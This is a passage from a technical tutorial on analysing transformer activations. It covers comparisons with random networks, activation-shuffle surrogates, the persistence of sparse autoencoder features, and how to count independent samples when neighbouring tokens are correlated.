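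Li and colleagues also found that a trained network keeps a faint trace of its starting weights. They could match trained networks to their starting weights for all four random draws they tested. The correlations were weak, so this is unlikely to distort a comparison of similarity curves, but it is still a reason to include a network with the model's actual starting weights among the random networks when those weights are available.

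### SAE features from random networks

Researchers often support claims about persistence by showing that the SAE features those claims rely on have sensible descriptions. Heap and colleagues tested whether such descriptions depend on training. They trained SAEs on activations from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on activations from randomized versions of the same models.

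For each SAE they sampled 100 features. A language model read passages in which a feature was active and wrote an explanation of the feature. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in further passages were the ones on which the feature was active. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped across the layers. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise at each occurrence, and the scores fell almost to chance, so the test does not give everything a high score. The random networks scored lower in the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of one-layer transformers in which similar scores separated trained from random networks.

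The likely explanation is that a random network preserves the identity of each token, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on, say, the word "the". Such a feature is very easy to describe and can exist without any training of the network. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores do not measure, which is how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, while features in random models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens.

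Heap and colleagues' result undermines the argument that SAE features reflect learned computation because their average score is good. It does not show that SAEs find nothing real in trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim this. Even a persistent feature with a convincing description needs its own comparison with a random network.

None of their scores measures how long a feature stays active. To get a baseline for persistence, a researcher would have to train a new SAE on the random network's activations, because the directions the original SAE learned have no particular meaning there. The persistence of the new features is hard to predict. A feature tied to a single token has a persistence of 1 unless the token occurs twice in a row. But if the average over earlier tokens makes up much of the activation, some features may switch on and stay on because that average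 changes slowly.

### What a difference between trained and random networks means

If similarity rises in the trained model and stays flat in the random ones, one uninteresting explanation is that attention is sharper in the trained model. The derivation assumed that attention spreads over all earlier tokens. If attention instead falls on five of them chosen at random at each position, and the position's own vector is not added, the expected cosine at a lag of 20 is 5/40 = 0.125 at position 40 and 5/400 = 0.0125 at position 400, because two random selections from a long text rarely overlap. The trend therefore reverses again without any learning in either version.

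How sharply attention concentrates depends strongly on the size of the weights. In Chi and colleagues' formula, making σ ten times larger multiplies the variance of the scores by 10,000, from 0.0079 to 79, and attention then concentrates on very few tokens. Zuo and colleagues saw the effect of this in their small random transformers. The nearer of two earlier tokens was the more similar one in 97 to 99 per cent of comparisons with σ = 0.02, but in only 55 to 73 per cent with σ = 0.2 (chance is 50 per cent).

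Trained models move away from uniform attention. Chi and colleagues trained a model without position encodings and found that its lowest layer still behaved much as their theory predicts for a random network, while higher layers did not. Giving a random network weights of the same size may not reproduce this shift, because training also adjusts the query and key weights to each other. A researcher could measure how widely each layer of the trained model spreads its attention, then scale the random network's query weights until each layer's spread matches. If the trained model still differs from the random one, the spread of attention alone does not explain the difference.

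Subtracting the random network's curve from the trained one isolates what was learned only if training leaves the original effect in place. Cagnetta and Acevedo saw it disappear, and in Zuo and colleagues' networks the preference for nearer tokens weakened with training, to between 76 and 85 per cent in the last layer. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, cite a similar finding for LSTMs, an older type of language network, in which untrained networks did better than trained ones at a test of word identity. Training can remove one source of similarity and introduce another, so two identical curves may have different causes, and a small difference between curves may conceal a large learned effect.

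Even a clear difference that passes all these checks shows only that training has an effect. Besides learning to represent what a text is about, a network develops attention sinks, directions that represent position, and a few activations with very large norms during training. Any of these could change the similarity between activations along a text, even if its tokens are random.

Testing random networks on both real and shuffled text shows how much of a pattern depends on both training and token order. In the continuing fictitious example, similarity in the trained model rises by 0.26 along real texts and by 0.20 when the researcher shuffles each document. Suppose it rises by 0.11 for real texts and 0.09 for shuffled ones in random networks. Token order can matter a little even there, because writers tend to repeat a word within a few sentences. Order then adds 0.06 in the trained model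 and 0.02 in the random ones, so 0.04 of the rise requires both training and the original order. The same comparison would address the gap in Hosseini and colleagues' straightening experiment.

Random networks can also be used to test whether a method of analysis finds structure that isn't there. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, point out that a popular method for locating linguistic concepts in activations also appears to find them in untrained models, because the method itself learns from labelled examples. They instead train a model briefly on a single altered sentence and then see which other sentences the change affects. They tested whether this separates two uses of the ending "-er", as in "teacher" and "taller". On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the separation was 0.74 to 0.89 in five trained models and 0.51 to 0.54 in their untrained versions. The near-chance scores in untrained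 models show that the method does not create the distinction. Comparing the two kinds of sentence within each trained model provides the evidence that it represents these two uses in particular.

Partly trained models can provide more specific evidence than random ones. Cagnetta and Acevedo, for example, used the model's prediction loss to tell when it had learned each level of the grammar. The plateau in autocorrelation at lags 4 to 7 was missing while the model was learning the hidden units of eight symbols, and it appeared one stage later. A random network could have shown only that the plateau requires training, whereas copies of the model saved during training link it to a particular stage of learning. Nobody has an equivalent list of what there is to learn from ordinary prose, so a researcher would have to choose a specific ability in advance, such as keeping track of who is speaking,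 and test each saved copy for both the ability and the pattern.

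## Rearranging activations that have already been computed

The controls described so far mostly require running a model again, with altered text or different weights. An activation shuffle instead takes the activations that a trained model produced from normal text and changes only their order. This takes little compute, and because the model processes only normal text, unusual input cannot explain a difference between the real and shuffled order. But an activation shuffle preserves far more information about the original text than a token shuffle does.

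### What an activation shuffle leaves in place

In the phrase "the river bank", the activation for "bank" can contain information from "river". A token shuffle reorders the words and runs the model again, so if "bank" moves to the front, its new activation can't contain information from "river" because no words come before it. An activation shuffle moves the existing vector instead, including any information about the river. The vector also keeps information about its original position, so an activation from position 400 still carries traces of that position after the shuffle.

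Rearranging activations cannot change measures that ignore order, such as the sequence mean, the average length of the activations and the share of tokens on which a feature is active. It also cannot change the intrinsic dimension that Viswanathan and colleagues measured within single texts, which is computed from the activations as an unordered set of points.

Even when a measure changes, the reason may have nothing to do with learning. In the untrained network that only averages, where the cosine is about √(s/t), similarity at a lag of 20 averages 0.93 over a text of 500 tokens. After an activation shuffle, the two vectors come from random positions, and the average falls to 0.67. The drop occurs only because averages at nearby positions share most of their tokens.

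### Growing dimension and its shuffled surrogate

Lubana and colleagues use rearranged data to criticise sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The SAE training objective adds up a separate term for each token. They show that this amounts to assuming that features are independent from one token to the next and have the same distribution at every position. They tested this assumption on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using texts from the Pile.

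One of their measures is the dimension from the first section: one divided by the average squared cosine between texts at the same position. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the shares of the activations' squared length that lie along each of their main directions. The average squared cosine is then the sum of the squared shares, and the dimension is

d = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the activations spread equally over k directions, each direction has 1/k of the squared length and d equals k. If one direction has half of the squared length and 100 others divide the rest equally, d is 1/(0.25 + 100 × 0.005²), or about 4, even though the activations spread over 101 directions.

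Lubana and colleagues made a surrogate by shuffling the activations within each text, using a different random order for each text. The dimension rose with position in both models but stayed almost flat in the surrogate.

After the shuffle, the activation at any position is a random draw from the whole text, so positions 40 and 400 have the same distribution and the surrogate curve is flat for any data. A real curve that differs from it shows only that the statistics change with position.

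This reveals little about content, as an example shows. Suppose every activation has a share f of its squared length along one direction common to all texts, and the rest is spread evenly over 1,000 other directions. The average squared cosine is then f² + (1 − f)²/1,000. If f is 0.08 in the first half of each text and 0.04 in the second, the dimension nearly triples, from 138 to 397. After the shuffle, it is 223 in both halves. But content occupies the same 1,000 directions throughout, and only the shared offset shrinks. Subtracting the positional mean before scaling the activations to length 1 would give a dimension of 1,000 in both halves.

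Estimating the dimension also involves no comparison between positions in the same text. If researchers randomly swapped activations between texts at each position, so that a sequence no longer followed any single text, every estimate would stay exactly the same. The growth therefore provides no direct evidence that a model carries anything forward from token to token.

### Averaging similarity along each lag

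Lubana and colleagues also mapped cosine similarity by position and lag, comparing each of a set of evenly spaced tokens with earlier ones. The pattern clearly varied with position, which they take as a sign of non-stationarity. They do not claim that similarity simply rises along a text.

The surrogate for this map replaces each similarity with the average over all pairs of positions at the same lag. For a text of T tokens and a lag of k, this is

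S̃(k) = (S(1, 1 + k) + S(2, 2 + k) + … + S(T − k, T)) / (T − k)

where S(i, j) is the similarity between positions i and j. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the similarities at lag 1 are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The surrogate has 0.6 in all three places. If the similarities at lag 2 are 0.3 and 0.5, both become 0.4. The surrogate keeps the way similarity falls with lag and removes every difference between positions, so it too is flat by construction.

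Averaging also removes chance variation. Even a stationary process produces a slightly uneven map when the number of texts is limited, so a real map will always differ from this surrogate. Researchers can split the texts into two groups and check whether the same positions stand out in both. They can also rotate each text's activations by a random number of places, moving those at the end to the front. This preserves a realistic amount of noise and keeps neighbours together, except at the join between the original end and start. In a 500-token text, the join affects only about 4 per cent of the pairs at a lag of 20.

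Another limitation is that the surrogate is a table of similarities, and there may be no activations that produce it. Take four activations a, a, −a and −a, where a has length 1. Their similarities at lag 1 are 1, −1 and 1, which average 1/3, and at lag 2 they are both −1. In the surrogate, the third activation would have to be the opposite of the first, and the second would need a similarity of 1/3 with both, which is impossible. Researchers therefore cannot use this surrogate to test other properties, such as dimension or curvature.

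The argument about SAEs only requires rejecting stationarity, the assumption that activations have the same statistics at every position. Any variation with position is enough to reject it, whatever the cause. The further interpretation, that later activations contain more concepts, needs a control that preserves the effects of position, because almost any transformer would fail a test of stationarity. Even the untrained network that only averages would fail, since √(s/t) changes with position at a fixed lag.

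Swapping activations between texts at each position is one such control for similarity. The swap keeps the mean activation at each position but breaks the links within each text, so the remaining similarity is the floor for unrelated texts described in the section on vector length. If similarity within texts changes differently from this floor, an offset common to all texts cannot fully explain the change. Averaging over shared earlier tokens could still fully explain it, because the swap also removes that overlap.

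### How much would 500 other vectors explain?

Lubana and colleagues report that up to 80 per cent of the variance of an activation can be explained by the 500 tokens before it. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the average activation at the target position, taken over many texts, from all the activations.
2. In each text, find the weighted sum of the preceding activations that comes closest to the target activation. This is the target's projection onto the subspace that those activations span.
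3. Divide the variance of these projections across texts by the variance of the target activations.

A random subspace with w dimensions out of D is equally likely to have any orientation, so it explains w/D of the variance on average. For 500 dimensions, this is 500/2,304 = 22 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 500/4,096 = 12 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. The plots in the version that Lubana and colleagues published at ICLR 2026 include a baseline labelled "random directions", which presumably corresponds to this calculation, and another labelled "first token". The preceding tokens explain much more of the variance than random directions would.

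Random directions are a weak baseline because real activations do not spread evenly over all dimensions. Suppose the activations from all texts lay within the same 300 directions. Any 500 activations would then normally span all 300 and explain all of the variance, even if they came from 500 different books. A more informative baseline would project each activation onto 500 activations from unrelated texts, at the same positions as the real context. Only the variance that the real context explains beyond this baseline would be specific to the text.

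The share explained by all earlier tokens also has to grow along a text, because adding a vector to the set can never make the best weighted sum worse. With 2,304 linearly independent vectors, the sum would explain every activation in Gemma 2 2B perfectly. Lubana and colleagues also plot results for fixed windows of 1, 9, 40 and 161 tokens, which are more useful for comparing positions because the number of vectors stays the same.

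The projection's weights, up to 500 of them, are fitted after the target is known, whereas a forecast's weights would have to be set beforehand, so a high share does not mean that the past can be used to forecast the next activation. Lubana and colleagues also trained a network to reconstruct activations in Gemma 2 2B from earlier ones alone. It explained 29 per cent of the variance for stories, 33 per cent for code and 40 per cent for web text. Even this network uses the current activation to set the weight of each earlier token.

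### Why shuffled activations settle on a plateau

Cagnetta and Acevedo use an activation shuffle for a narrower question, to which it is well suited. They attribute the autocorrelation's plateau at long lags in deep layers to an offset shared by all tokens of a text, but the plateau could also mean that the influence of earlier tokens fades very slowly. When they shuffled Gemma 2 2B's activations within each text, the autocorrelation became flat, at a level that was higher in deeper layers.

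A short calculation gives this level. Let x₁ to x_T be the activations of one text after subtracting the positional means. Let m be their sequence mean and V their average squared distance from m. The dot products of all pairs, including each activation with itself, add up to the squared length of the total:

|x₁ + … + x_T|² = T²|m|²

The products of activations with themselves add up to T|m|² + TV. Removing them leaves T(T − 1)|m|² − TV for the T(T − 1) pairs of different tokens. Their average is therefore

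|m|² − V/(T − 1)

After a random shuffle, every pair of activations is equally likely to occupy any two positions, so the expected dot product is the same at every nonzero lag. For n activations with mean m and mean squared distance V from that mean, it equals ‖m‖² − V/(n − 1). For example, three one-dimensional activations with values 1, 2 and 6 have m = 3 and V = 14/3, so the formula gives 9 − 7/3 = 20/3. This matches the average of the three pairwise products, 2, 6 and 12.

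The small correction brings the expected plateau down to zero when the tokens of a text have nothing in common. Even then, their mean is not exactly zero, and its squared length averages V/(T − 1). In Cagnetta and Acevedo's data, the correction was below 0.01.

Subtracting the sequence mean removed the plateau. Across the five models, autocorrelation summed over lags grew through most of the network before subtraction, but levelled off around the middle afterwards. The long tails in the deepest layers therefore come largely from the shared offset, and only the autocorrelation that remains after subtraction reflects changes along the text.

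### Artifact or topic?

The sequence mean represents how a text differs from the average text, because the positional means have already been removed. Cagnetta and Acevedo write that the two components "need not be viewed as signal and artifact", since the sequence mean may carry information that matters throughout the text, such as a stable topic.

The sequence mean can reflect a text's vocabulary, its formatting or the influence of its first token, as well as its topic. A flat, positive autocorrelation, or plateau, occurs even in untrained networks. Embeddings contain no context, so a plateau there must come from vocabulary, and researchers should first check how much higher the plateau is in deeper layers. They could then compare sequence means between documents. If topic matters most, the means of two articles about volcanoes by different writers should be closer than those of two articles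 on different subjects by the same writer. Shuffling the tokens within each document would show how much of this closeness comes from the words alone, regardless of their order.

Subtracting the sequence mean can badly distort tests of whether similarity rises along a text. Suppose a topic component grows steadily from 0 at the start of a text to 1 at the end. Its contribution to the dot product between neighbours is then about 0.01 a tenth of the way through, 0.25 halfway and 0.81 nine tenths of the way through. The component's sequence mean is 0.5. Subtracting this mean from the component before taking the dot products changes the three contributions to about 0.16, 0 and 0.16, so they fall and then rise instead of rising throughout. A researcher who wants to know whether a topic builds up should show the curve with and without subtracting the sequence mean.

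### Negative similarity in short texts

Once the sequence mean is subtracted, the activations add up to zero. The dot products between different tokens therefore average −V/(T − 1), where T is the number of tokens and V is the mean squared length of the centered activations. Dividing by V gives an autocorrelation of −1/(T − 1). For shuffled activations, the autocorrelation is therefore −0.005 on average in a text of 200 tokens and −0.11 in a text of ten.

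The bias can be much larger when the activations are in their real order. If neighbouring activations are alike, the products at short lags are positive, and negative products at longer lags must offset them. For example, if each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise, the true autocorrelation at a lag of 20 is 0.9²⁰, or 0.12. Once each sequence's mean is subtracted, the expected estimate is about 0.10 for sequences of 1,000 tokens, but −0.29 for sequences of 50. A negative autocorrelation at long lags is therefore not evidence that short texts change subject. Texts of different lengths will also give different autocorrelation curves even if the same process produced them.

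The same constraint affects totals over lags. Cagnetta and Acevedo compare the last token of each sample with all earlier ones. After the sequence mean is subtracted, the earlier deviations add up to the negative of the last one, so their dot products with it add up to minus its squared length. Apart from the effects of rescaling the vectors, a total over every lag would therefore be the same however persistent the features were. A total is informative only if it stops at shorter lags. Their formula does not give an upper limit on the lag, and the choice of limit could affect which layers appear to have the most autocorrelation.

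### How long would a feature stay active by chance?

Cagnetta and Acevedo applied the same shuffle to SAE features. For the 1,000 most active features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B, they measured the average persistence, or run length, which grew from 1.1 tokens in layer 0 to 1.8 in deeper layers. This growth could arise simply because features that are active more often have longer runs by chance.

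Suppose a feature is active on a fraction f of tokens, independently each time. Once a run has started, it continues to the next token with probability f and ends with probability 1 − f. The probability of a run of exactly n tokens is f to the power n − 1, times 1 − f, and the average length is

(1 − f)(1 + 2f + 3f² + …) = 1/(1 − f)

The formula gives an average run of 2 tokens for a feature active on half of all tokens, and 10 tokens for one active on 90 per cent. In each layer, the selected features were active on 3 to 7 per cent of tokens on average, for which the formula gives an average run of only 1.03 to 1.08 tokens.

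Shuffling tokens across the whole corpus produced run lengths that matched the chance formula and did not grow with depth. Shuffling within each text produced average runs of 1.1 to 1.3 tokens, because features are concentrated in particular texts. A feature that is active on 23 per cent of tokens in about a fifth of texts, and never in the others, has an overall frequency of about 0.05. After a shuffle within texts, its runs average 1/(1 − 0.23) = 1.3 tokens. The rest of the growth, up to 1.8 tokens, depends on the order of activations within texts, not on frequency.

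Token position might still explain runs that disappear when activations are shuffled within each text. For example, a feature that is active only on the first ten tokens of every 200-token text has an average run length of ten tokens in real order and about 1.05 after the shuffle, although it carries no information about content. Exchanging the feature's values between texts at each position would keep these runs but break up the runs of a feature that follows a text's topic.

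The definition of a run also affects the chance level. An SAE can switch a weakly active feature off for a single token, so Cagnetta and Acevedo also joined runs separated by one inactive token. This raised the average run length by 10 to 44 per cent, depending on the layer, but didn't change the ranking of the layers. For a typical feature, 5 to 11 per cent of runs were followed by such a gap. By chance, the fraction would equal the feature's frequency f, which was 3 to 7 per cent, so many of these gaps need not be errors.

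Joining runs lengthens them in shuffled data too. If the joined run includes the inactive token, its average length by chance is

(1 + f(1 − f)) / (1 − f)²

After shuffling, a feature active on 23 per cent of tokens has an average run length of 2.0 tokens if runs separated by a single inactive token are joined, compared with 1.3 if they are not. Cagnetta and Acevedo's main comparison of layers uses joined runs, but their shuffle uses unjoined ones. A matching baseline would apply the same joining rule to the shuffled features.

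They also tested whether persistent features contribute to the similarity between activations. They took long runs in the deepest available layer and used the last token of each run as a reference. They then removed the feature's direction from the earlier activations in the run and measured the change in their average dot product with the reference. Removing one persistent feature lowered this average by 3 to 13 per cent across the five models, compared with less than 1 per cent for a feature that was active only briefly.

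However, the two kinds of feature differ in more than persistence. In Gemma 2 9B, the persistent feature typically accounted for 1.2 per cent of an activation's squared length, compared with 0.29 per cent for the brief one. The persistent feature was also active at the reference token by design, so removing it is more likely to reduce the dot product.

The comparison was more revealing when the reference was moved to the token just after the run, where the persistent feature was no longer active. On the Pile, the reduction shrank from 3.9 to 0.4 per cent in Gemma 2 2B, but only from 12.2 to 8.4 per cent in the small Pythia 160M. So most of the effect in Pythia did not require the feature to be active at the reference token. The researchers had subtracted only the average for the layer, so part of the sequence mean may lie along the same direction. Repeating the test after subtracting the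 sequence mean would show how much of the reduction comes from the feature's run.

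## Counting independent samples when neighbouring tokens are alike

Every comparison so far needs an error bar. If similarity rises by 0.26 along real texts and by 0.20 along shuffled ones, the gap of 0.06 means little unless it is large compared with the variation between samples of text. The usual standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of samples. A few dozen documents contain tens of thousands of tokens, so counting each token as a sample gives a tiny standard error. The true error is larger because neighbouring tokens carry much of the same information.

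### How correlation increases the error of an average

Suppose a researcher measures a quantity at each of n tokens, such as the cosine with the activation 20 tokens earlier, and averages the results. Each value has variance σ², and values k tokens apart have correlation ρ(k). The variance of their sum is the sum of all variances and covariances. There are n variances, and n − k pairs at each lag k, each of which counts twice. Dividing by n² gives

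Var(average) = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρ(k)]

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. For independent values the bracket equals 1. The effective sample size, n_eff, is n divided by the bracket.

If the correlation decays geometrically, ρ(k) is r to the power k. In a long text the bracket is then about 1 + 2(r + r² + …) = (1 + r)/(1 − r), so

n_eff ≈ n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

For 1,000 tokens with r = 0.9, the effective number of independent samples is 1,000 × 0.1/1.9, or about 53. The true standard error is √19, or about 4.4, times the usual one, which treats the tokens as independent. A 95 per cent confidence interval based on the usual standard error therefore contains the true average only about 35 per cent of the time.

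Here r is the correlation between successive values of the measured quantity, not the similarity between activations. Neighbouring activations can be very similar even if the measured quantity varies independently from token to token.

The shortcut uses only the correlation at lag 1, so it can greatly overestimate the number of independent samples when correlation decays slowly. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 at lag 1 and then falls as one over the square root of the lag, the rate given earlier for slow alternation between common and rare words. For 1,000 tokens, the shortcut gives 333 independent samples, but the full sum gives 24. For 10,000 tokens, the full sum gives only 75.

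Estimating r within one text subtracts that text's average, so it also misses any offset that all the tokens share, like the one Cagnetta and Acevedo found in deep layers. The resulting error bar shows how precisely the tokens determine the average for that text, but not how much the average would differ in another text.

### The design effect

To generalise beyond one text, researchers need several documents. Suppose each document has m tokens, and any two tokens in the same document have correlation c. Each token then has m − 1 companions, and each companion adds c to the bracket:

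design effect = 1 + (m − 1)c

The effective sample size is the total number of tokens divided by the design effect. For 100 documents of 500 tokens with c = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.2 = 100.8, so the 50,000 tokens are equivalent to about 500 independent samples. The table shows other cases with c still at 0.2.

| Documents | Tokens per document | Total tokens | Effective sample size |
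|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 463 |
| 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 496 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 4,630 |

The effective size cannot exceed the number of documents divided by c, which is 500 here, however long the documents are. Adding documents raises this limit. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found the same kind of limit when language models rated an item repeatedly. For the most correlated model, going from ten to twenty ratings raised the effective number of ratings only from 1.116 to 1.123.

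In real text, c is the average correlation over all pairs of tokens in a document, so it can depend on the document's length. With geometric decay at r = 0.9 and no shared offset, c is 0.035 for documents of 500 tokens and 0.0036 for documents of 5,000. Longer documents do help in that case, and c estimated from short documents would be wrong for long ones.

Unequal document lengths reduce the number of independent samples further. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) replaces m with the sum of the squared document sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. With 90 documents of 100 tokens and 10 of 4,100, the average is still 500 tokens, but the adjusted m is 3,380, and the 50,000 tokens count as only 74 independent samples. Giving every document equal weight raises this to about 480, but the estimate is then an average over documents instead of tokens.

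The effective sample size also depends on which statistic is being estimated. Noonan estimated percentiles of the scores using about 1,000 rows drawn as whole documents. The rows were worth 217 independent samples for the median and 621 for the 95th percentile, because the tendency of scores from the same document to fall on the same side of the cutoff more often than chance was weaker at the 95th percentile.

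Converting scores to binary values can also increase the correlation between them. In a question-answering dataset, Noonan found a correlation of about −0.003 between scores from the same paragraph, but 0.064 after converting the scores to "above" or "below" the 90th percentile. A study that counts active SAE features should therefore estimate c from the on-off values it counts, not from the features' strengths.

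### One number per document

The simplest correction makes the document the sample:

1. Compute the quantity of interest separately in each document.
2. Average the results over documents.
3. Divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of documents.

This works for any pattern of correlation within documents, provided the documents are independent and each is long enough to yield a meaningful number. With few documents, the interval should use the t distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution.

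For a claim that similarity rises, the number for each document should be the rise itself. Suppose early and late similarity each have a standard deviation of 0.10 across documents, and correlate at 0.8. The rise then has a standard deviation of 0.10 × √(2 × 0.2) = 0.063, and 100 documents give a standard error of 0.006. Treating the early and late values as coming from different documents would give a standard error of 0.014. Ignoring the grouping makes this error bar too wide, because subtracting the early value from the late one cancels each document's offset.

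*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of how often language models name individual people, collected 2,400 answers, 20 per prompt. For comparisons between prompts, these were equivalent to 407 independent answers. To compare models, the study shuffled outcomes within each prompt and did not apply the design effect, because every model answered the same prompts.

Several studies of model internals treat a group of related observations as one sample. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, average each feature's squared activation over the tokens of a document, then use documents as the samples for statistical inference. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all responses to them. For one measurement, counting each row as a sample would have inflated the effective sample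 size more than a hundredfold. One of the study's analyses, however, counts 195 rows from 75 prompts as separate samples.

Counting only independent samples can leave too little data to support a claim. *EpiKV* (2026), which correlates token scores layer by layer, counts reasoning traces instead of tokens. One set of mathematics problems had 72 traces, which gave a standard error of 0.12 on each correlation. Another had only 11, which gave a standard error of 0.30, and the paper makes no claims about individual layers for that set.

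### Resampling whole documents

Some quantities have no value for a single document. The dimension that Lubana and colleagues track, for example, compares activations between texts. For these, researchers can use a document-level bootstrap:

1. From b documents, draw b at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all tokens of each drawn document in their original order.
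3. Repeat the entire analysis on this sample.
4. Do this at least 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

Repeating the entire analysis for each resample matters when the analysis includes a selection step. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) resamples 75 articles 1,000 times and ranks the SAE features again each time, so the intervals include uncertainty about which features rank highest.

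Texts repeated in a bootstrap sample can distort comparisons between texts. With 500 texts, the probability that a pair in the sample consists of two copies of the same text is 1/500, and such a pair has a squared cosine of 1. If the true average squared cosine is 0.005, which gives a dimension of 200, the bootstrap average is about 0.007, which gives a dimension of 143. Leaving out pairs of copies fixes this.

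Studies of token pairs need document resampling even more, because a text of 1,024 tokens has over half a million pairs. *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (Xiang, 2026) measures how paragraph boundaries affect attention between pairs, and resamples documents. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (2026) also keeps windows from the same document together.

A hierarchical bootstrap samples documents, then samples again within each one. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as more conservative, in a setting where the groups are people and the samples are their texts. Sampling individual tokens within a document would destroy the order that temporal patterns depend on.

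The document bootstrap assumes that documents are independent and that there are enough of them. If three documents supply most of the tokens, the result depends mainly on how often each sample includes those three.

### Cluster-robust errors and mixed models

Researchers often fit a regression to all tokens, for example to predict similarity from position and token frequency. Cluster-robust standard errors leave the fit unchanged and correct only the estimate of its uncertainty. For a simple average, the calculation subtracts the overall average from every value, adds up the differences within each document, squares these totals and sums them over documents. The standard error is the square root of this sum divided by the total number of tokens. If a document's values all lie above the average, its differences add up instead of cancelling, which increases the standard error.

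*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied this correction to reading tests for Anthropic's models. On DROP, which had 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 1.34 points, 3.05 times the uncorrected one, so the questions carried as much information as about 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.10.

The method allows any correlation within documents but needs many documents. *GYROval* (2026) cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups, and notes that with 11 to 20 groups, tests at the 5 per cent level reject a true null hypothesis 8 to 12 per cent of the time. *Position* (2025) is stricter and advises against intervals based on the central limit theorem for language model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

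Data can also be grouped in two ways at once. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) combines up to 2,700 fictional biographies with 116 survey questions, and clusters by both. The large effects remained after this clustering, but several small ones for race and age did not.

A mixed model instead describes the correlation explicitly. Its simplest form gives each document a random offset, which implies the same correlation c between any two tokens in the same document. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that this model accounts for the same correlation as Miller's formula if the correlation really is equal, but only approximates it if some groups are more uniform than others.

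The assumption is usually false for tokens, because neighbouring tokens are more alike than distant ones. Researchers can add a term for correlation that decays with lag. To test a claim about position, they also need a random slope, which lets the rise differ between documents. If the true rise varies across documents with a standard deviation of 0.10, 100 documents cannot give a standard error below 0.01. The standard error from a model with only offsets would keep shrinking as the documents got longer.

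### When there is only one long text

With a single novel, there are no other documents to resample. A moving-block bootstrap resamples stretches of the novel instead. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) credits Künsch (1989) with introducing the method for stationary data. It has four steps:

1. Compute the quantity at every token first, so that no similarity compares tokens on either side of an artificial join.
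2. List all overlapping blocks of L successive values.
3. Draw n/L blocks with replacement and average their values.
4. Repeat many times, and use the standard deviation of the averages as the standard error.

Ordinary resampling of single tokens is the case L = 1. As *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) explains, it destroys the dependence between values and so understates uncertainty. Blocks partly preserve correlation at lags shorter than L. The table gives approximate results for 1,000 tokens with r = 0.9.

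| Block length | Typical standard error, as a share of the correct one | Separate blocks in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 61% | 100 |
| 50 | 88% | 20 |
| 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 200 | 87% | 5 |

Short blocks miss much of the correlation. Very long blocks each cover so much of the text that their averages cannot differ much from the text's own average, and there are too few of them for a reliable estimate. For geometric decay in a long text, the length that best balances bias against noise in the estimated variance is about

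L ≈ (6n r² / (1 − r²)²)^(1/3)

This gives 51 here. Even at that length, the error bar is on average about 12 per cent too short, so a borderline result is suspect.

If the form of decay is unknown, researchers can try several block lengths and see where the interval stops widening. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) used blocks of 5 and 10 consecutive batches of validation text. The intervals were at most 9 per cent wider than with single batches, and no conclusion changed. Researchers can also test the settings on simulated data with a known answer, as *Markov reads Pushkin, again* (2026) did before applying the method to Pushkin's verse novel *Evgenij Onegin*. In its pilot simulations, the estimation error stayed within about 10 per cent.

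Thinning means keeping only every k-th token. Keeping every 20th of the 1,000 tokens leaves 50, with a correlation of 0.9²⁰ = 0.12 between neighbours. These 50 are equivalent to about 39 independent samples, compared with 53 for the full text. Thinning discards information, but it saves computation and makes the usual formula nearly correct if the correlation falls to near zero within the gap. It does not remove an offset shared by all the tokens in a document. In the table of documents above, keeping 10 tokens from each of 100 documents still gives an effective sample size of 357, not 1,000.

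### Why a trend breaks these methods

The shortcut and the moving-block bootstrap assume stationary data. If similarity rises steadily by 0.26 along a text, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.05 around the rise, the trend contributes a variance of 0.26²/12 = 0.0056 and the noise contributes 0.0025. Neighbouring values then have a measured correlation of 0.69, so the shortcut would count 1,000 tokens as about 180 independent samples, even though their deviations from the trend are independent.

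A block bootstrap has a worse problem, because it can move a block from the end of the text to the beginning. The resampled texts have no consistent rise, so their spread around zero is not a confidence interval for the rise in the real text.

Researchers with many documents can avoid the problem by resampling whole documents, which keeps every value in its position. With only one text, they can fit a trend, resample blocks of the deviations from it and add the trend back. This requires knowing the trend's shape, and in a single text a slow random drift can look just like a trend. Testing whether such a drift is related to another slowly changing series is a separate task that requires surrogate tests and contiguous data splits.

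### Choosing the unit of analysis

Documents can also belong to groups, such as chapters from the same book or prompts that share a template or source text. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that safety tests often build prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrases, so counting prompts overstates the amount of evidence. If 1,000 prompts come from 20 templates, researchers who want to generalise to new templates should resample the 20 templates.

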